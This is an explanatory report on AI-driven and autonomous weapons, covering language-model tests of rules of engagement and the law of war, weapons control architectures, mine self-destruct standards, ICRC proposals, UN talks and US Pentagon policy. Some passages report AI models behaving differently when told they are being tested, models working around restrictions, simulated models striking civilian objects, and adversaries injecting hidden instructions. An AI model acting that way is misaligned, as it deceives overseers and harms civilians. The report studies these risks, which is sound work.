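In the test, all four models received the same ten typed commands in the same sequence. Two were routine, including one to move a drone to the east gate. Others reported unknown vehicles, sometimes at two gates at once, or the loss of a drone. The command to send everything to the east gate was written to conflict with the rules. None of the commands called for force, so the test shows very little about the rules on lethal force.

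Solanki and colleagues scored the results in two ways. Under the strict measure, the system had to carry out every required action exactly and break no rule. Under the lenient measure, which they call hybrid, JudgeLLM could accept a plan that broadly achieved the aim. Gemma-2B, the smallest model, passed all ten commands on both measures. LLaMA-3.1-8B passed eight on the lenient measure and seven on the strict one. Judging by the results for each category, Mistral-7B passed nine on the lenient measure and Qwen-2.5-7B passed two. Average delays ranged from 4.17 seconds for Gemma to 6.79 seconds for Qwen on a desktop computer without a graphics processor.

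Some models obeyed the order to send everything to the east gate and left other gates uncovered. This failed the strict measure but could still pass the lenient one if the checkpoint as a whole remained under watch. The lenient measure may be reasonable for guarding gates, but only the strict one would be useful for a rule about shooting people, since a plan that achieves the mission by breaking the rule is what the rule should prevent.

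Ten successes out of ten are also weak evidence of reliability. If Gemma's true success rate were only 74%, it would still pass all ten independent commands about one time in twenty. The paper also reports an F1 score, which combines two measures of how often success verdicts are correct, of 0.95 for Gemma rather than a perfect 1. This raises a further doubt, because nine correct passes and one mistaken pass would give that score. The paper does not explain who or what decided which verdicts were correct.

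A simulation like this can show that the parts work together, and it can expose a bad model cheaply. Qwen mishandled simple orders even with perfect sensor data, so it is unlikely to do better in the field. Gemma's success is much weaker evidence of how it would perform there, because the simulation did not include sensor noise, poor communications or an enemy trying to mislead the system.

Models may also behave better when they know they are being tested. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to rate from 0 to 100 how willing they were to start a war, given forecasts of success, public support, casualties and cost. When one added sentence told the models that this was a test of their alignment with human values, the average rating fell from 20.7 to 7.3, and every model's rating fell. The chance of success had the largest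 effect on the ratings of 17 models without the sentence, but civilian deaths had the largest effect for 12 models with it.

The question was about starting a war, not following rules of engagement, and few tests would be so easy to recognize as tests. But a model that recognizes a simulation may show more restraint in it than in actual use. Testers should therefore compare runs that look like tests with runs that look like ordinary operations.

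### Other tests of models and the law of war

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a much harder test. Its 136 scenarios are drawn from conflicts since 1945, with the names of countries removed, and involve problems such as human shields and military targets next to protected buildings. Nine models each drafted a plan of action for every scenario. Three language models then marked the plans using checklists written by three experts in military law.

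| Models | Legal constraints respected |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.0–92.0% |
| Three large open models | 75.6–82.2% |
| Three small models that can run on a laptop | 31.0–38.5% |
| The same small models, compressed to 4-bit precision | 7.5–14.5% |

Compression stores a model's numbers less precisely so that the model fits on smaller hardware, such as a vehicle's onboard computer. Solanki and colleagues also used small models at 4-bit precision, so their good results are probably due in large part to easy commands. Even the best score leaves a large risk in a long operation. If a model satisfies 92% of constraints and its errors are independent, it will satisfy twenty in a row only about 19% of the time.

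Models that identified more of the relevant legal constraints also complied more often, which suggests that most violations occurred because the model missed a constraint. The small models often proposed strikes on hospitals or civilian areas without mentioning that these were protected. Compliance rose by an average of 3.8 percentage points when the five models capable of step-by-step reasoning used it before answering. Li and colleagues suggest instructing a model to list three legal constraints before it recommends anything, which would take an army almost no effort.

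The models handled missing information badly. When the experimenters deleted much of a scenario, the models did not generally become more cautious or ask for clarification. They tended to rely on whatever remained, such as troop numbers, and ignored what was missing. A system with ROE-10, or with Petraeus's ban on strikes when nobody could assess the risk, should become more cautious when information is missing. This kind of failure would matter most in jammed or smoky conditions, when an army would most need the rule to work.

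The exact scores call for some caution. Three of the tested models also served as markers, which may have favoured them, and developers have released newer models since the tests in early 2026. On a sample of 27 scenarios, five models agreed with human experts 88.9% of the time on average when they used the checklists, compared with 71.1% when they used their own judgement. That supports having a checker like JudgeLLM, provided that experts turn broad rules into specific questions for it, although the markers still disagreed with the experts in about one case in nine.

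*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* tested language models over a longer crisis. Toby Drinkall of the Oxford Internet Institute ran 90 simulated conflicts in which GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 or LLaMA-3.1 chose actions for opposing countries over several turns. All three models attacked civilian objects. LLaMA chose an average of 3.47 such strikes per simulation and Gemini 0.90. The average simulated civilian toll of the chosen strikes rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. These are older models, but the rise suggests that restraint may weaken during a conflict if it depends on a model's judgement. A casualty limit written in ordinary code would stay the same throughout.

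Models do better when asked only what the rules are. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, rules of engagement and American military ethics rules. The best model averaged 95.4% and the weakest one listed averaged 81.1%. In one question about self-defence, keeping force to the absolute minimum regardless of the mission is a wrong answer, because American rules of engagement allow more. The benchmark is a fair test of knowledge, but a high score does not show that a model would follow a stricter rule from a commander.

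Refusing openly illegal requests is fairly easy for models. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes an experiment by Mavi, Găitan and Coronado in which eight models received 322 prompts that plainly asked for violations of IHL, and most of the models refused more than 90%. Real orders are seldom so plainly illegal. In the tests by Li and colleagues, GPT-5.4 Pro refused 18.4% of scenarios and Claude Opus 4.6 refused 8.1%, yet Claude complied with the law more often. All three commercial models refused scenarios linked to the Arab–Israeli conflict, while no model refused any set in the former Soviet Union. These refusals probably reflect limits set by the models' makers, and an army could not rely on them to match its own ROE.

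### Rules in English and rules in code

Rules in English are much easier to write and change than rules in code. A military lawyer can read "attempt de-escalation before containment or force", object to it and write a better version in minutes. Arkin's governor would first need a coded definition of de-escalation. A language model can also apply a rule to cases that nobody listed. A man waving a white shirt from a car window does not meet a coded definition of surrender based on raised hands, but a model given a description of him may well identify the gesture as surrender.

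Unlike a prohibition in Arkin's governor, a rule written in English only makes a forbidden action less likely. The model's answer may depend on the wording of the order or the other rules in the prompt. An enemy could also feed the system text with hidden instructions, or alter the rules file, as Solanki and colleagues acknowledge. In 2026, AI laboratories reported that their own models had sometimes worked around restrictions instead of stopping.

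An army can combine rules written in code with rules written in English. The checkpoint system already limits the model to a list of predefined commands, so if the list contains no command to fire, the model cannot cause a shot by misreading the English rules. For an armed version, programmers could put the permitted area, the time limit and a sixty-second warning into code, and leave de-escalation and unclear intent to English rules that can only block a shot. The model might still misjudge a person's intent and let the weapon fire at him, but not outside the area or before the warning period ended.

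### Signing the orders

Written rules do not restrain anyone who can edit them. To address this, *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, November 2026) proposes the Autonomy Under Law Architecture. Under it, a planner writes a mission plan in the usual military format and pairs its paragraphs with coded rules about what the machine may do. The officer who approves the plan signs it cryptographically. The signature depends on the file's exact contents, so any change invalidates it. The rules of engagement and the commander's intent are signed in the same way.

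A separate program, the "legal interlock", checks each action against the signed rules before the machine acts, and a chip in the machine can enforce the result. The machine stores the rules, so they still apply if it loses contact. It has authority to act only within the area and time set in the plan, and an order withdrawing that authority takes effect when contact returns. For some kinds of attack, the plan can require agreement from the separate interlocks of several named officers.

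The proposal also ties the weapons review to a registered version of the system. If an update or learning in the field changes the model, the next check should detect the difference, and the machine can lose some or all of its authority. *WARBENCH* shows why the exact version matters. Compressing Llama-3.2-3B from 16-bit to 4-bit precision cut its legal compliance from 31.0% to 7.5%, although a buyer might consider both the same model. For the checkpoint system, the registered version would also have to include the prompts and the retrieval program, because they determine which rules the model receives.

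If engineers built all this as described, nobody could quietly delete the de-escalation rule, send the machine a forged order or load a model the reviewers had not examined. An investigator could also find out who had approved each set of rules. But this is still only a design, and Blycha and colleagues say their claims about what it would prevent still need a formal specification and an analysis of possible attacks. Their worked military example is a fictional search-and-rescue drone in the mountains, and they leave lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper.

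Signatures would not make the sensors more accurate or settle what "hostile intent" means. Rules that need interpretation would go to another piece of software or to a person, and the commander and his lawyer would still judge distinction and proportionality. Blycha and colleagues accept that badly drafted rules could do more harm than they prevent, and that the system would record a careless approval but not stop it.

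It would also do little to stop senior commanders from loosening the rules. Israel's high command could have signed its order of 7 October 2023 properly, and the system would then have enforced the new limit of twenty as strictly as the old ones. It would, however, have kept a dated record of who loosened the limit. Blycha and colleagues want the register to be independent of the organizations that use the AI, which would make such a record harder to suppress. Defence ministries may resist this, since they keep most of their ROE secret.

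## Self-destructing mines and proposed limits on time, place and target

A mine that blows itself up after four hours needs only a clock, whereas a language model has to interpret "hostile intent" before it can obey a rule about it. Governments negotiated limits of this kind long before they discussed armed robots. In 1907 they agreed that unanchored sea mines must become harmless within an hour after the people who laid them lose control of them.

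### The 1996 standard for scattered mines

The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) has separate protocols for particular weapons. Its parties amended the mines protocol in May 1996 to add a standard for "remotely delivered" anti-personnel mines, which artillery, rockets or aircraft scatter from a distance. Engineers must design these mines so that no more than 10% of activated mines fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine also needs a back-up, such as a battery that runs down, so that no more than one activated mine in 1,000 still works after 120 days.

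If an army scatters 10,000 such mines and all of them activate, the standard allows these numbers:

| Time after laying | Mines that may still work under the protocol | Ordinary long-lived mines |
|---|---|---|
| First day | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| After 30 days | 1,000 | Nearly 10,000 |
| After 120 days | 10 | Nearly 10,000 |

If 1,000 mines fail to self-destruct, the back-up must disable at least 990 of them, or 99%, because 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. The disabled mines still contain explosive, and a deminer cannot tell them from any that still work, so the back-up protects people who walk across the field but does little for those who have to clear it.

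In many designs, the mine also needs battery power to detonate when someone steps on it. A dead battery may stop the mine from destroying itself, but it also makes the mine harmless. This principle is useful for other weapons because a robot whose gun needs a continuous signal from a timer will stop firing if the timer breaks.

Testers can check whether mines meet the standard without judging anyone's intent. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one mine in 1,000 still works after 120 days, they need to test about 3,000 representative mines and find none still working. But the percentages cover only activated mines, so they exclude a mine that lands badly and never arms, even though someone still has to remove it.

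The standard also does not make the mine able to distinguish a soldier from a child during the 30 days. The protocol addresses the risk to civilians through other duties, such as warning them, where circumstances permit, before scattering mines. Soldiers may still lay long-lived anti-personnel mines by hand if they fence, mark and monitor the area.

### American timers and tests

The United States joined the amended protocol in 1999, and its scatterable mines stay active for less time than the protocol allows. Depending on the model and setting, they self-destruct after four hours, 48 hours or 15 days, and their batteries run down within about 90 days. If 10,000 mines last 30 days, people nearby face 300,000 mine-days of danger, compared with about 1,700 if the mines last four hours. The shorter timers are a restraint beyond what the law requires, though they also suit an army that expects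 to advance over the same ground.

In one model, the Modular Pack Mine System, soldiers can restart the four-hour self-destruct timer by radio up to three times, so the mines can last about thirteen hours. A commander can therefore keep the minefield active longer during a battle but cannot make it permanent.

American policy also restricted long-lived mines more than the protocol, which allows both anti-personnel and anti-vehicle types under certain conditions. In 1996 President Clinton gave up long-lived anti-personnel mines except in Korea and for training. In 2004 President Bush promised that after 2010 the United States would use no long-lived mines anywhere, including those designed to destroy vehicles.

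The State Department supported the Bush policy by reporting that in more than 60,000 tests, only one mine had failed to self-destruct on time, and that it had exploded an hour late. If the tests were representative of war, the true rate of late explosions would be below about one in 12,000, with 95% confidence.

Experience in Kuwait raises doubts about whether self-destructing mines were as reliable as the Pentagon claimed. In 2002 Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office, examined American forces' use of roughly 118,000 of these mines in the 1991 Gulf War. At the Pentagon's claimed failure rate of one in 10,000, about 12 would have failed to self-destruct, but a contractor clearing one of seven sectors in Kuwait reported finding almost 2,000.

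That is about 1.7% of all the mines used, which is within the protocol's 10% limit but more than 150 times the rate the Pentagon claimed. Some of these mines may never have armed, and the count does not show that any could still explode if stepped on. But it does show that a timer that is reliable on a test range may leave many more duds when mines are dropped in a hurry onto sand. A maker of autonomous weapons who promises a time limit should expect inspectors to ask for similar evidence from the field.

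### Thirty years of policy reversals

The rules on where American forces may use anti-personnel mines have changed far more often than the mines.

| Year | US policy on anti-personnel mines |
|---|---|
| 1996 | Clinton gives up long-lived ones, except in Korea and for training |
| 1998 | Clinton sets a goal of joining the Ottawa ban by 2006 if the Pentagon finds alternatives |
| 2004 | Bush drops that goal but promises to give up all long-lived mines after 2010 |
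| 2014 | Obama forbids use outside the Korean peninsula |
| 2020 | Trump lets regional commanders authorize self-destructing mines anywhere |
| 2022 | Biden restores the Korean limit |
| 2024 | Biden approves a supply of self-destructing mines to Ukraine |
| 2025 | Defense Secretary Hegseth revokes the Biden policy, according to the Washington Post, and orders a new one without the geographic limit |

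The limit on place was an order that officials could remove with a memorandum, while the limit on time was built into the fuse. Trump's 2020 policy kept the self-destruct requirement, but even if it had not, nobody could have made existing mines last for years without rebuilding them. This is some of the best evidence that a fixed design can preserve restraint through changes of government. The comparison is imperfect because short-lived mines also help the army that uses them, so no president had much reason to abolish the timers.

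### The total ban

The Ottawa Convention of 1997 forbids its parties to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines that go off when a person touches or approaches them, including mines that self-destruct. The parties may still use charges that a soldier detonates after seeing who is there, and keep mines designed for vehicles.

A ban is easier to enforce than the 1996 standard. An inspector who finds a crate of scatterable anti-personnel mines in a party's arsenal doesn't need to test 3,000 of them, because having them is a breach unless the state is keeping a few for training or is still within its deadline for destroying them. More than 160 states joined the ban, though the United States, Russia and China did not, and mine casualties fell greatly in the years that followed.

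In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, gave notice that they would leave the treaty, arguing that they might need mines to stop an invasion. Withdrawal takes six months, and a state at war when the six months end stays legally bound until the war is over. No presidential policy on mines has offered that protection. Ukraine, already at war, still announced in 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, although the text does not provide for suspension.

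### The Red Cross proposals

The ICRC's position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) calls on states to treat other autonomous weapons in a similar way, banning some and strictly limiting the rest. The ICRC regards mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons and presents their history as a warning. States agreed restrictions on mines in 1980 and stricter ones in 1996, and most then decided that only a ban would be enough for anti-personnel mines.

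Users of an autonomous weapon may not know whom it will strike, or when and where. The ICRC therefore concludes that they must make sure in advance that every strike the weapon could carry out, anywhere in the area and at any time while it is active, would be lawful. This is feasible only if the number of possible strikes is small.

Lawyers disagree about whether such an attack begins when a person activates the weapon or when its sensors find a target. The ICRC holds that it begins at activation, and cites the amended mines protocol, which applies several of its rules from the moment soldiers lay a mine. On this view, a commander cannot postpone the legal judgement until the weapon encounters somebody, because no person is making a judgement at that point.

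The ICRC maintains that its proposals are grounded in existing law, but it does not treat all of them as law already.

| Proposal | What the ICRC derives from existing law | What a treaty would add |
|---|---|---|
| No weapons whose effects users cannot understand, predict and explain | Already unlawful, because using one is like firing blind | An express ban |
| No autonomous weapons that target people | Hard to use lawfully in any realistic battle | A complete ban, partly for ethical reasons |
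| Only targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars | Very hard to be sure that other objects are lawful targets when the weapon strikes | A fixed limit on target types |
| Limits on duration, area and number of attacks, and no use where civilians are present | Users need strict limits to judge every possible strike | Express limits that apply even where a state thinks it could attack lawfully without them |
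| Supervision and a way to switch the weapon off, or self-destruction where that is not feasible | Users must do what is feasible to cancel an attack that has become unlawful | A general requirement for design and use |

The ban on unpredictable weapons is close to what most lawyers would accept, though the ICRC applies it broadly. The ICRC thinks weapons that keep learning after activation are probably indiscriminate by nature, along with some swarms whose behaviour emerges from interactions between the machines.

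The ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people goes beyond the usual reading of the law. Its case rests on how quickly a person's status can change, since a soldier can be wounded or begin to surrender within seconds, and a weapon that works from a general target profile may miss the signs. The ICRC thinks an army that used many such weapons, unable to recognize surrender or wounds, might breach the rule against fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. A possible breach in some circumstances is a reason for restrictions, but the ICRC needs its practical and ethical arguments to justify a complete ban.

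The condition that no civilians be present is also stricter than the proportionality rule. The ICRC argues that a user who doesn't know where a strike will happen cannot weigh civilian deaths against the value of the target. This argument is convincing for a weapon that searches a city for several hours, but much less so for one that a soldier sends into a single building.

The ICRC says states should already be imposing many of these limits through weapons reviews. It wants a treaty anyway because states disagree about what existing law requires, so each would review its weapons against a different standard. It also notes that armies today mostly use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians and with an operator watching. Much of the proposal would therefore make current practice binding before armies abandon it.

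### What the limits do to a weapon

These limits would protect the lone soldier in the trench from autonomous weapons, even those without software for recognizing surrender. A robot that may attack only tanks is not allowed to fire at a man on foot, whether he is armed, wounded or running away. An infantryman or a remote operator could still shoot him, because the ban applies only to autonomous attacks.

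The type of target also affects how likely a weapon is to attack the wrong thing. In the ICRC's examples, a weapon set to detect the sonar signature and shape of a particular military submarine is unlikely to attack a merchant ship, but one set to detect the pickup trucks enemy soldiers use could easily attack a family fleeing in the same model.

Limits on time and area work differently. In an invented case, a drone hunts military trucks. Civilian trucks appear at a rate of *r* per square kilometre per hour, and the drone wrongly attacks a share *q* of those it encounters. Over an area *A* and a time *T*, the expected number of wrongful attacks is

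*r* × *A* × *T* × *q*

With *r* = 0.02 and *q* = 5%, a drone that covers 100 square kilometres for ten hours makes one wrongful attack on average. One that covers 20 square kilometres for two hours makes an average of 0.04, or one every 25 missions. Each mission does far less harm, even though the drone's software is no better at telling trucks apart.

The smaller mission also finds far fewer military trucks. If they are spread in the same way, the ratio of wrongful to rightful attacks stays the same, and an army that sends out 25 of the smaller missions can expect as many wrongful attacks as before. To improve the ratio, a commander has to use the limits to choose a better place and time, such as a military road after civilians have left the area. Limits on time and area therefore make restraint possible but don't guarantee it, much as a limit on casualties per strike in Gaza did not limit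 total casualties.

A limit on the number of attacks helps most when something has gone wrong. If a software fault makes the drone treat every white truck as a military one, the drone might destroy twenty in an afternoon. A limit of two would stop it long before anyone had identified the fault.

### From draft limits to the Geneva decision

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by government experts working under the CCW, included several of these ideas. It proposed that states limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. It also proposed that they restrict autonomous weapons to a defined perimeter and to "military objects", and ensure that the weapons could be switched off by people or would destroy or disable themselves. Another proposed measure would prevent a weapon from significantly changing its mission parameters without human intervention.

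The draft was weaker than the ICRC's plan in several ways. It had no express ban on targeting people, although a literal reading of "military objects" might rule them out as targets, and it introduced the limits with "should". It also contained no figures, so a state could meet a duty to limit "duration" by setting a limit of an hour or a year. The mines protocol sets figures that engineers can design to, 30 days and 10%.

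The experts adopted their final report by consensus in September 2026, after the United States and Russia demanded late changes. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which summarizes a Washington Post investigation, reports that the two delegations removed a requirement that the weapons be "predictable" and "reliable", and a provision that people should review targets identified by AI before an attack. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) called the result "significantly watered down". At a meeting the following week, France said the report's omissions included limits on a weapon's changes to its own mission parameters, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

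The CCW's 128 parties met in Geneva in November to decide what to do next. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding protocol. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to one. But the CCW works by consensus, so one objection was enough to block the proposal.

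*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the last night. It was written for an advocacy group that wants a treaty and is based partly on what delegates said in the corridors. At about two in the morning, the text contained a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

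On 21 November 2026 the conference agreed to this version. The expert group will meet in 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons, and states will decide only after the drafting whether it will be binding. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called this a significant step forward, while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, as acknowledging that people could see the glass as half full or half empty. Every party, including the major military powers, has accepted the task of writing a text, which is progress, but any of them can still block the result.

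Russia and the United States oppose binding rules for overlapping reasons. Russia told the September meeting that existing law fully covers these weapons and that it had heard no convincing argument for further restrictions. It added that autonomy could reduce the harm weapons do, and that each state should choose its own methods of human control. The United States prefers voluntary norms. In September it asked for more time to work out how existing rules apply and when states should review modified weapons. It also proposed that states voluntarily exchange information about their practice.

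Both positions allow limits on time, place and target. An army can adopt all of them as policy, and the American mine timers show that it may have good military reasons to do so. The two sides disagree about whether other states should be able to hold an army to those limits.

### The case against the limits

The most obvious objection is that the limits remove much of what makes the weapons useful. A minefield that self-destructs after four hours cannot guard a border all winter. A small country facing a large army may want robots that watch a long front for weeks and shoot at infantry, because it lacks the soldiers to do so. Weapons that may only attack tanks and radars would also be nearly useless against rebels who travel in civilian pickups.

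Self-destructing mines have military drawbacks. The General Accounting Office found that some American commanders in the Gulf War were reluctant to use even short-lived mines because they feared for the safety and mobility of their own troops. A longer-lasting minefield would have been worse for them. Short timers are a greater disadvantage to an army on the defensive, which helps explain why the states that left the Ottawa Convention were ones preparing to defend their territory.

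Strict limits could also lead to more civilian deaths. In Wood's example of the command centre, the ICRC's proposed rules would forbid sending in the small armed drone autonomously, because it targets people and would operate where civilians are present, but they would allow the bomb, which would kill more civilians. This is a serious problem for the proposal. The attacker could avoid it by flying the same drone by remote control, which Article 57 might require if feasible. But if the enemy is jamming the link, the attacker would have to choose between using the bomb and using neither weapon.

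A separate worry is that a state that keeps its promises may face an enemy that doesn't. The ICRC itself blames the survival of anti-personnel mines on military powers that won't give them up before their potential adversaries do. It argues that bans work best before anyone has fielded the weapon, as with blinding lasers in 1995. That argument applies less and less to autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch cites growing reports of their use on the battlefield, although the ICRC still says they are normally used against objects rather than people.

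Cheating would also be harder to detect than with mines. An investigator who finds a live anti-personnel mine four months after an army scattered it has physical evidence, but a drone that explodes on its target usually destroys its own records. The same drone might be lawful when a person triggers the strike and banned in autonomous mode, and from outside nobody can tell whether the operator or the software chose the target. Signed logs of the kind Blycha and colleagues propose could show which, but only if states let outsiders read them.

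A drone's permitted time and area may be numbers in a file, which are easier to change than the fuse and battery that determine a mine's life. A software update could extend two hours to ten, or replace a target profile for tanks with one for people. An enemy could also broadcast false satellite signals so that the drone miscalculates its position and attacks outside the permitted area. The draft rule on mission parameters would have covered changes that the weapon makes by itself, but not limits that its owner deliberately loosens.

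Designers can put some of the limits back into hardware. A small battery restricts how long a drone can fly, whatever its software permits. A sensor that detects only radar signals cannot easily guide an attack on a person, while a camera can guide one on almost any target. A compromise on time, modeled on the Modular Pack Mine System, would let operators renew a short period a few times but not exceed a fixed total. Each of these choices also makes the weapon less useful for lawful attacks, so a buyer would have to want the restraint enough to accept that loss. A drone with a large battery, a camera and a two-hour limit in its software might pass a weapons review that it would fail after an update, so it is important to settle when states must review a modified weapon.

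## How the United States reviews and tests autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which officials usually cite as Directive 3000.09, sets out who must approve an autonomous weapon, what tests it needs, and which changes require another review. It was the first major update since 2012, according to *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (Scharre, 2023). Scharre led the group that drafted the original directive. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the new version turned a vague process into a usable procedure, including a flowchart, but added no major new limits on the weapons.

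The directive is an internal order that a deputy defense secretary signed and a successor could replace. It does not apply to mines, cyber weapons, or systems that are not weapons, so it would probably not cover software that only ranks targets, as Lavender did.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive requires a weapon's design to leave the people who command and operate it room for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate". *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), a commentary on American defence legislation, cites an explanation by Kelley Sayler, an analyst who advises Congress. In Sayler's reading, a person must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate without manual control. An officer who studies a map of the abandoned trench and sends in the robot may therefore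 have exercised enough judgment before the robot meets anyone.

Other parts are more concrete. A weapon must complete its attacks within a time and area "consistent with commander and operator intentions". If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator before continuing. This resembles the limits the ICRC wants in a treaty, except that the commander chooses the time and area. A drone that searches for targets across a province for a week meets the requirement if its commander intended that. Operators must also have clear ways to switch functions on and off, and engineers must protect the weapon against tampering.

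### Who has to approve a weapon

An autonomous weapon needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the armed forces field it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions. The third official is the under secretary for research in the first decision and the under secretary for acquisition in the second.

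Before development, reviewers check that the design allows for human judgment and accounts for risks to people who are not targets, and that there is a test plan and a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, they want results from tests under realistic conditions, trained operators, a completed legal review, and proof that engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon if it behaves in unintended ways.

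Many weapons do not need this senior review, as some examples show.

| Weapon | Senior review |
|---|---|
| Robot that fires only at people an operator has selected | No, because it is semi-autonomous |
| Robot that chooses which enemy soldiers to shoot | Yes |
| Drone that searches for military trucks and attacks them | Yes |
| Supervised gun that defends a crewed ship against incoming missiles | No |
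| Supervised gun that defends an uncrewed boat against attacking drones | No |
| Jammer that chooses which enemy radios to disable | No, because it is non-lethal and acts only on equipment |

The directive exempts weapons that select their own targets from senior approval only if those targets are equipment. A weapon that selects people on its own needs either senior approval or a waiver. This is the closest the directive comes to the ICRC's proposed ban on such weapons, but it only adds a step that a government in favour of the weapon can easily complete.

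The directive also distinguishes between selecting a specific group of targets and selecting a type of target. A weapon can count as semi-autonomous if its operator picks a particular formation of tanks for it to attack, but not if the operator picks only a model of tank. Lawyers still disagree over whether a whole class of targets can be a "specific military objective", but the Pentagon has chosen the narrower reading when deciding who must approve a weapon.

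In cases of "urgent military need", the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review. The waiver does not cover the separate duties to test the weapon and review its legality. Basumallik and colleagues explain that, under the defence act for 2026, the department must now notify the congressional defence committees of each waiver within 30 days, in an unclassified notice that gives the reasons for the waiver and its expected duration.

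It is unclear how often the department has used the review. Human Rights Watch (2023) quotes a 2019 report by congressional researchers that found no weapon known to have gone through it. In January 2023 a Pentagon official declined to tell campaigners whether any had. The armed forces may have proposed only exempt weapons, or the reviews may have been secret. Congress has since required yearly reports, through 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons that the department approves and deploys.

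### Which parts go beyond the law

The services must have lawyers examine every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon that they plan to buy or modify, including those exempt from senior review. The lawyers must consider domestic and international law, especially the law of war. Article 36 of Protocol I requires a similar review by the states that joined it.

| Part of the directive | Compared with IHL |
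|---|---|
| Use weapons in accordance with the law of war and applicable treaties | Restates it |
| Use them in accordance with the rules of engagement | Goes further whenever those rules do |
| Review the legality of new and modified weapons | Close to Article 36 |
| Allow appropriate human judgment | No article of Protocol I uses the phrase, though some lawyers think that existing rules imply something similar |
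| Keep attacks within the intended time and area | Supports the duty of precaution but is more specific |
| Obtain approval from senior officials twice | Goes further, because IHL leaves states to decide who approves a weapon |
| Test against an enemy who adapts | More detailed than anything in Protocol I |

Most of the additions are procedural. They make an American weapon less likely to attack something its commander did not intend, but they do not require the commander to try to kill fewer people. The robot that shoots the unarmed soldier in the trench could pass every check. The soldier is an enemy combatant and the intended target, so the rule about risks to "non-targets" does not protect him.

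Rules of engagement could still bring restraint beyond the law into the review. Before a weapon is fielded, the officials must verify that users can operate it in accordance with any rules "reasonably expected to be applicable". If they expect commanders to order a warning before firing, or to require near certainty that no civilian is present, they have grounds to reject a weapon that cannot follow such an order. They would be checking only that the weapon is capable of restraint, and later commanders and presidents would decide whether to order it.

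### When the software changes

A new version of an approved weapon needs both senior reviews again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ "substantially" from the earlier version's, and the differences take it outside what the officials approved. Adding autonomous target selection to a remotely operated robot also requires both reviews, unless the new use is exempt. If a contractor replaces a drone's target profile for tanks with one for infantry, the drone clearly needs both reviews again, because its targets have changed.

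Smaller changes are harder to classify. Suppose the approved trench robot waits sixty seconds after a warning, and an update cuts the wait to five. The mission and targets stay the same, and only one number in the algorithm changes. An official could reasonably decide that this is not a substantial difference, even though five seconds might not give a frightened soldier enough time to put down his rifle. If the original approval treated the wait as an adjustable setting, nobody would need to ask whether the difference was substantial. Officials who want a restraint to last could make it a condition of the approval, so that the approval would no longer cover the weapon if the restraint were removed.

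The department also wants engineers to be able to reprogram a weapon quickly to correct unintended behaviour. They could use the same ability to remove a warning just as quickly, as with rules sent by radio.

### The directive in December 2026

The 2023 directive still appears to be in force. Basumallik and colleagues treated it as current policy in July 2026, and Tan argued the same month for updating the Pentagon's definitions without overhauling them. The defence act for 2024 requires the Pentagon to brief Congress within 30 days of changing the directive, so it would be difficult to replace it secretly.

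The organizations around the directive are changing faster than the directive itself. In July, Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered a single manager to oversee unmanned systems (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). A new drone command is due to begin operating by October 2027, with a mission to build cheap unmanned forces quickly and in large numbers (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). In a January strategy memo, Hegseth had written that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly was riskier than imperfect alignment. Officials who share that view can apply the unchanged directive much more loosely, because it leaves them to interpret "appropriate", "substantially" and "sufficient confidence".

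### The Senate committee's text

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the yearly defence act that would put much of the directive into law. The vote was 18 to 9, according to Breaking Defense's *SASC's $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the provisions. Most came from a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted them. Others came from Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*.

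The text keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but gives it more content. An autonomous weapon would have to:

- allow human operators to supervise it and give them enough data to do so
- include a way to intervene or stop it, and fail-safes that let a person take manual control
- keep records of the data and logic it used to select targets
- comply with rules of engagement and Pentagon policy as well as international law.

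The committee would also write the senior review into law and require tests to show that weapons work as expected "against adaptive adversaries". A new repository would collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. A separate provision would forbid using AI or autonomy to decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The committee still urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

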